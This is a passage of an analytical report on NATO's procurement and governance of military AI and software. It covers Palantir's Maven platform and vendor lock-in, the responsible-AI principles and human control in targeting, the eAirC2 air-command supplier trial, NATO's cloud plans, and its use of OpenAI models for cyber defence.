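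Mosley's assurance that there was no "kill switch" followed a scare over another American supplier. In October 2026 Ukraine reported that terminals for Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to intercept Russian drones. American and Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting explanations. Ukrainian and European officials suspected political pressure, because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries.

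Starshield is an imperfect comparison for Maven because SpaceX runs the satellites itself and can change the service for a customer at any time. MSS NATO runs on NATO's own servers, so if David's description is right, Palantir would find it much harder to interrupt NATO's service.

*NATO's digital arsenal* (2026), an essay from the European think tank ECFR, describes a more worrying precedent. The essay covers American military software in general, with a drone operating system as its main case. When Britain and France gave Ukraine their Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, Ukraine could not at first fire them at targets inside Russia. The missiles were European, but their mission-planning software and data fell under American arms-export rules, so the United States could block such strikes by withholding approval, without switching anything off. NATO and Palantir have not published the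 terms that would show whether similar rules could limit what ACO does with Maven.

Owning the data therefore addresses only part of the criticism. It protects NATO's secrets and, together with control of the servers, makes a sudden shutdown unlikely. But control over updates is mostly the power to refuse them. Unless NATO also has the source code and engineers who can maintain it, only Palantir can fix a newly discovered security flaw or adapt the software to a new kind of sensor. Bradley's statement that NATO owns the software might mean that it has the source code, or only that it has paid for the right to use the software.

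Switching suppliers would also be difficult for NATO. It could take its data with it, but it would have to rebuild the connections to at least 15 systems, replace more than 50 applications and retrain thousands of people. Such dependence on a supplier, because leaving would cost too much or take too long, is called vendor lock-in. It grows as the task force succeeds, since David measures progress by the number of connected systems, applications and users.

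David stresses that the platform is open to other companies. Firms from France, Germany, Finland and the UK have connected their tools to it, and NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, chose ten more prototypes from 425 applications in 2026. This gives European firms a way to take part, but a start-up that builds its product around Maven also has a reason to want NATO to keep it.

Admiral Vandier's argument that no rival could have delivered in time explains why NATO accepted the dependence in 2025, but it does not show that the dependence is small.

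ECFR proposes that the allies use software whose source code every participating government can inspect, and that an independent multinational body certify and distribute it. It compares this to Linux, the open-source operating system that many companies adapt and none controls. If the United States refused, Europe and its closest partners would build their own, which ECFR admits would be expensive. It would probably also be slow, and ACO would need other software in the meantime. A cheaper first step would be for NATO to move one important application and its data to another platform and measure how long it took. Member states would learn more from this about how easily they could leave their current platform than from any statement about who owns the data.

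### Responsible use and the human role in targeting

NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. The revised strategy of 2024 kept them. In short, they are:

- **Lawfulness:** NATO and its members develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law.
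- **Responsibility and accountability:** people apply judgement and care, and humans remain clearly responsible.
- **Explainability and traceability:** the people who use and review an application can understand it well enough for its purpose.
- **Reliability:** each application has well-defined uses, and developers test its safety, security and robustness for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governability:** people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off the system.
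- **Bias mitigation:** developers and users take active steps to reduce unintended bias.

Little is public about how NATO applies the principles to Maven. NCIA reported in a single line that in 2025 it had "advanced compliance" with them across its AI work, without giving details or mentioning MSS. David told Defence iQ that NATO's suppliers must share its values and be willing to explain how their algorithms work, but he did not say how NATO had checked this with Palantir.

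The data lineage is the best evidence that NATO has built one of the principles into the system. It supports traceability well, because a reviewer can see which reports went into a recommendation. It does much less for explainability, because a commander can know which reports a language model used and still not know why it ranked one plan above another.

NATO also lacks common rules for judging what AI produces. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, described how two member states might each train an AI model on their own satellite images and produce contradictory reports, leaving the commander with no agreed basis for choosing between them. Lynch wants standards for how states document their models and mark AI-assisted reports, and for how confident a model must be before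 anyone acts on its output. MSS NATO could put both reports on one screen and show where each came from, but the commander would still need such standards to judge which model to trust.

These gaps matter most in targeting. David said that NATO was connecting a multinational "sensor-shooter kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it. He also said that a human must stay "in the loop for lethal engagement" and that AI offers options but does not make the decision. Lubecke, describing how machines should exchange data in land warfare, told AFCEA that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough control to change the course of a battle that was going badly. The two statements are compatible if "have to" includes every decision to kill, but Lubecke did not say whether it does.

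A human decision can also become a formality if the software works fast enough. Jessica Dorsey, a Dutch university lecturer, called Maven's speed worrying and pointed to the American and Israeli attack on Iran, which hit 5,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Kort.news. That is an average of one every 69 seconds. The rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some targets in advance. The attack was not a NATO operation, but American forces used the Maven Smart System extensively in it, and NATO bought its version partly to make decisions faster.

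David's "digital staff officer" raises a related problem because it would vet the options before the commander sees them. A commander who chooses among three plans is making a real decision, but is unlikely to notice if the software discarded a better fourth plan or made an error about a building in all three. The adequacy of NATO's safeguards depends on who must approve a target in MSS NATO, what evidence they see and how much time they have, none of which NATO has published.

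## Dylan Browne's first year (December 2025–December 2026)

Dylan Browne took over NCIA on 12 December 2025, almost nine months after the agency finalised the Maven deal. The Agency Supervisory Board had approved his appointment earlier that year. Scheid and Decamps had both worked for NATO before they got the job, but Browne came from the satellite business. According to his official NCIA biography, *Dr Dylan Browne*, he began at the European Space Agency and founded several companies, one of which he sold to Airbus in 2007. He later held senior posts at Airbus Defence and Space and at OneWeb, which operates satellites in low orbit. He also ran the mobility side of Kuiper, Amazon's satellite broadband programme.

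Browne's biography lists no earlier NATO post. He presumably knows how large technology companies price and plan their products, which should help an agency that buys from them, but he had to learn how NATO's committees work. Much of what NCIA delivered in 2026 began under Decamps, including MSS NATO, which reached full technical operational capability that June.

### Three suppliers on trial for air command

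NATO's air commanders decide which aircraft fly where, track what else is in the sky and assign fighters or missile batteries to threats. The Enhanced Air Command and Control programme (eAirC2) is meant to give them a new digital platform for this work. On 7 July 2026, at an industry forum held with NATO's summit in Ankara, NCIA signed contracts with three rival suppliers: Palantir, the French company Athea, and Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software.

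All three had come through a competition, but NATO will keep only one. NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026) sets out the remaining steps:

1. Each company installs its system in NATO's own environments.
2. NATO tests the systems against its operational requirements and on realistic missions.
3. The companies submit their final offers.
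4. NATO chooses one system for long-term use.

In a competition on paper, NATO compares descriptions, references and prices, and evaluators have to judge whether to believe a bidder's promise that its software will read data from NATO's existing air defence systems. Once the software is running on NATO's equipment, they can test that promise, time how long an operator takes to redirect aircraft after a missile warning, and count how many of the company's engineers have to stay on site to keep everything working. NATO could not compare rivals this way when it bought Maven, because that was a sole-source purchase.

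The order of the steps should also help NATO get a better price. Each company makes its final offer while two others are still competing, and by then NATO knows what each system is worth to it. A buyer who tests a product only after signing a long-term contract has much less bargaining power.

Testers could also use a trial to measure vendor lock-in by moving one supplier's data into another's system. NCIA says the platform will use open standards but does not mention such a test in its announcement.

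The trial takes time and effort because NATO has to install, connect and secure the three companies' systems and find operators to run missions on each, and it will then discard two of them. With Maven, NATO went from requirement to contract in six months, whereas the eAirC2 contracts only start the trial. NATO will recover some of that time, since the winner's system will already be installed when NATO chooses it. NCIA did not announce the value of the contracts, the length of the tests or a date for the decision.

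Palantir starts with an advantage because its engineers have already connected MSS NATO to many of ACO's systems, and many of the staff know its software. If it does best in the trial, NATO will need to work out how much of the lead comes from the product and how much from the 2025 purchase. A platform that already works with MSS NATO would save effort, but ACO would then depend on one company for both its general planning software and its air command.

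The shortlist also weakens Admiral Vandier's claim that Palantir had no real competitor, because NATO found two other companies it thought worth testing on a large military data platform. However, air command is a narrower task than Maven's, and a company ready for a trial in 2026 may not have been ready for use in 2025.

Browne's part in choosing this method is unclear. He had been in office for less than seven months, so the competition may well have begun before he arrived, and an independent programme office under Nils Schroeter leads eAirC2. At the signing, Browne called the project "a tangible demonstration of NATO innovation and cooperation with industry". The announcement describes a data platform and does not mention AI, but AI tools for air operations would need the shared data that the platform is supposed to provide.

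### The warfighting cloud

The next day, NATO's leaders issued *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, which has one sentence on cloud computing and AI: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." They gave no budget or deadline for either and did not say who would do the work, although they pledged €70 billion to Ukraine for 2026 in the same text. The present tense suggests they were describing work already under way as much as promising something new. NATO (2026) left the cloud and the models out of its list of the summit's key announcements.

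Browne gave more detail in November, when he described a digital environment that would link command centres with aircraft, ships and submarines, with cyber security built into the design. According to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026), he also said that the leaders had agreed to "establish" the cloud, which is slightly firmer wording than the declaration's.

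No single organisation can build such a cloud for the whole alliance. According to AFCEA's *NATO and EDA Eye 2030 Deadline for Cloud, AI and Emerging Technology* (2026), Nathan Anderson, a digital policy adviser at the US mission to NATO, said the aim was an alliance-wide system by 2030 that lets people reach data at every level of classification. He counted 33 participants, the 32 member states and NATO's own organisation. Each would keep its own cloud and control its data, and common rules would let participants exchange the data they agree to share. The declaration's word "interoperable" fits this design, which would allow governments to choose a supplier that isn't American.

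NCIA's main job is to build NATO's own part, working up through the levels of classification. The unclassified level is the furthest along. By the end of 2025 the agency had moved 17 of 20 applications to its public cloud, and it expected to move the other three and close its last two local data centres by April 2026.

The next level is NATO Restricted, the lowest grade of classified information. NCIA planned to choose a company to manage this cloud, the Protected Business Network, in May 2026 and to start moving users in June. It signed the contract with the consulting and technology company Accenture on 7 July (NATO, 2026), so the June start was probably delayed. NCIA expects the network to reach its full capability across NATO's organisation by 2029.

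ACO keeps its plans and much of its intelligence on Secret networks, so the Secret level matters most for AI in military operations. NCIA is merging several of these networks into one that serves 32 locations. In June 2025, while Decamps was still in charge, it hired the American company Leidos to build the first modern private cloud (one reserved for a single customer) on NATO's operational network, to replace what NCIA (2025) called outdated infrastructure. In the longer term, the agency plans a Secret network that uses several clouds and is designed for AI, and it aims to reach full capability in 2030.

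Using several clouds would make NATO less dependent on any one provider, as long as its applications can move between them. AI makes such a system harder to design because large models run on many specialised chips, usually in commercial data centres that NATO has not cleared for Secret data. NATO can buy the chips for its own sites or rent a specially secured part of someone else's site.

Allied Command Transformation is exploring the second option. In June 2026 it invited bids for a prototype "off-premises" cloud, outside NATO's own buildings, for data up to Secret, and listed AI-enabled decisions as one of its purposes (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026). The command runs this purchase itself, so NCIA will have to make its own Secret network compatible with whatever the prototype produces.

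*Nato struggle to keep up with allies' cloud adoption* (Hill, 2026) reported that Romania and other member states were adopting cloud services faster than NATO's own institutions. This could make the 33 clouds harder to connect if each settles on its own formats first. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued in an April 2026 brief that NATO already has capable sensors and that its problems are speed, integration and trust. States keep their data in separate systems and share it selectively. The council warned that new technology could make these problems worse unless the allies also invest in shared infrastructure and clear standards.

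NCIA is working on the technical side of this problem. In May 2026 its engineers helped present the Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, a project on secure sharing and common rules for data, at a NATO event in Istanbul (NCIA, 2026). Such a system can make sharing safer and easier, but Browne and his engineers cannot make a government share a satellite image if it does not trust its allies with it.

### What Browne told suppliers in İzmir

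Browne gave his main speech to industry at NATO Edge 2026, NCIA's conference in İzmir, Türkiye, held from 17 to 19 November. He urged NATO to adopt military technology faster and said it needed new capabilities ready before a conflict starts. He also asked suppliers to deliver on time and within budget.

He said NCIA planned to generate €2.7 billion in business opportunities over the next two years, in AI, cyber security, cloud services, command systems and space. That averages €1.35 billion a year, about 6% more than the €1.27 billion of contracts NCIA awarded in 2025, so the increase is probably small. The two figures may not cover the same things, since an opportunity is a contract that NCIA expects to offer and may later delay or cancel. EconoTimes reported no separate figure for AI.

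Browne's call for speed was aimed partly at the military commands and the member states, because NCIA cannot start a competition until they have acted.

### AI in the laboratories

On 1 July 2026 Browne showed NCIA's laboratories in The Hague to Air Chief Marshal Sir Johnny Stringer, the deputy commander of ACO. Browne said afterwards that the agency was "experimenting with" AI applications that people use through "intuitive natural language prompts", according to NCIA (2026). An officer would type a request in ordinary words instead of learning each program's menus.

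The engineers demonstrated a secure chatbot and SANDI, a classified environment where NATO's data scientists and allied forces can test new models before anyone relies on them. SANDI may be more important than the chatbot, because NATO could use it to measure the accuracy of its AI tools on real classified data. NCIA did not say which models it had tested there or how they had performed.

Stringer also saw Red Spider, an NCIA project that combines intelligence into one picture to share across the alliance. ACO bought MSS NATO partly for the same purpose. Red Spider may serve people or networks that MSS NATO does not reach, but NCIA did not explain how the two relate.

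### AI in cyber defence

NCIA has gone further with AI in cyber defence. On 17 November, the day NATO Edge opened, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that the company was working with NCIA to give NATO's core institutions access to its cyber security models. The access comes through Daybreak, an OpenAI programme in which vetted defenders use the models to review software for flaws, investigate suspicious activity, and write and test repairs. In 2021 the staff of NCIA's cyber centre were still collecting data to train their own detection software.

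OpenAI said NATO used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and the count includes both the models' input and their output. At that rate NATO would process more than 100,000 tokens every second. But the figure is a peak, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not specify the period. Token counts are also a poor measure of results, because a model that goes through a large program many times uses a huge number of tokens whether or not it finds anything.

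The EU's cyber agency and its computer emergency team used several companies' models to look for flaws in 27 software projects, according to *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026). The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84. That is a low rate of false alarms, although it does not show how many flaws the models missed. Poland's emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of a widely sold brand of network equipment, and its researchers checked the findings on real devices. These results are good reasons to expect that the same models can help NATO, but there is no comparable count for NATO's own systems.

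Browne's comment on the OpenAI work was mostly about money. He said that NCIA would learn about token consumption and costs from wider use, which would help it "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". At an average of one dollar per million tokens, a month at the peak rate would cost $300,000. As in the eAirC2 trial, NCIA would learn from use before making a larger purchase. The difference is that NCIA will learn a lot about OpenAI's models but can compare them fairly with a rival's only if it runs both on the same code. Otherwise OpenAI will have an advantage from being first, as Palantir does in air command.

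### The tenfold rise in spending

*NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2 December 2026) reported that NATO was using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems while American and Canadian officials dealt with intrusions that involved AI. The official in the headline was apparently Browne.

Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, said the alliance's yearly spending on cyber defence had grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The report did not give the year the rise began, so the rate of growth is unclear. Tenfold growth would mean about 58% a year over five years, or about 26% over ten.

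NCIA's €70 million security upgrade of 2020–2024 cost roughly €14 million a year. That would be consistent with a total in the tens of millions at the start of the decade, so most of the increase may be recent. But NATO had other cyber spending at the time, so one project cannot establish the baseline. The amounts also look far too small to include what member states spend on defending their own networks.

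AI only partly explains the rise. Ellermann-Kingombe also pointed to threats from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. He said that years could once pass between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack using it, but that AI could cut this to hours or even minutes. If he is right, finding flaws faster will help NATO only if it can also repair them faster. A repair to a classified military system may first need testing and security approval, which can easily take longer than a few hours.
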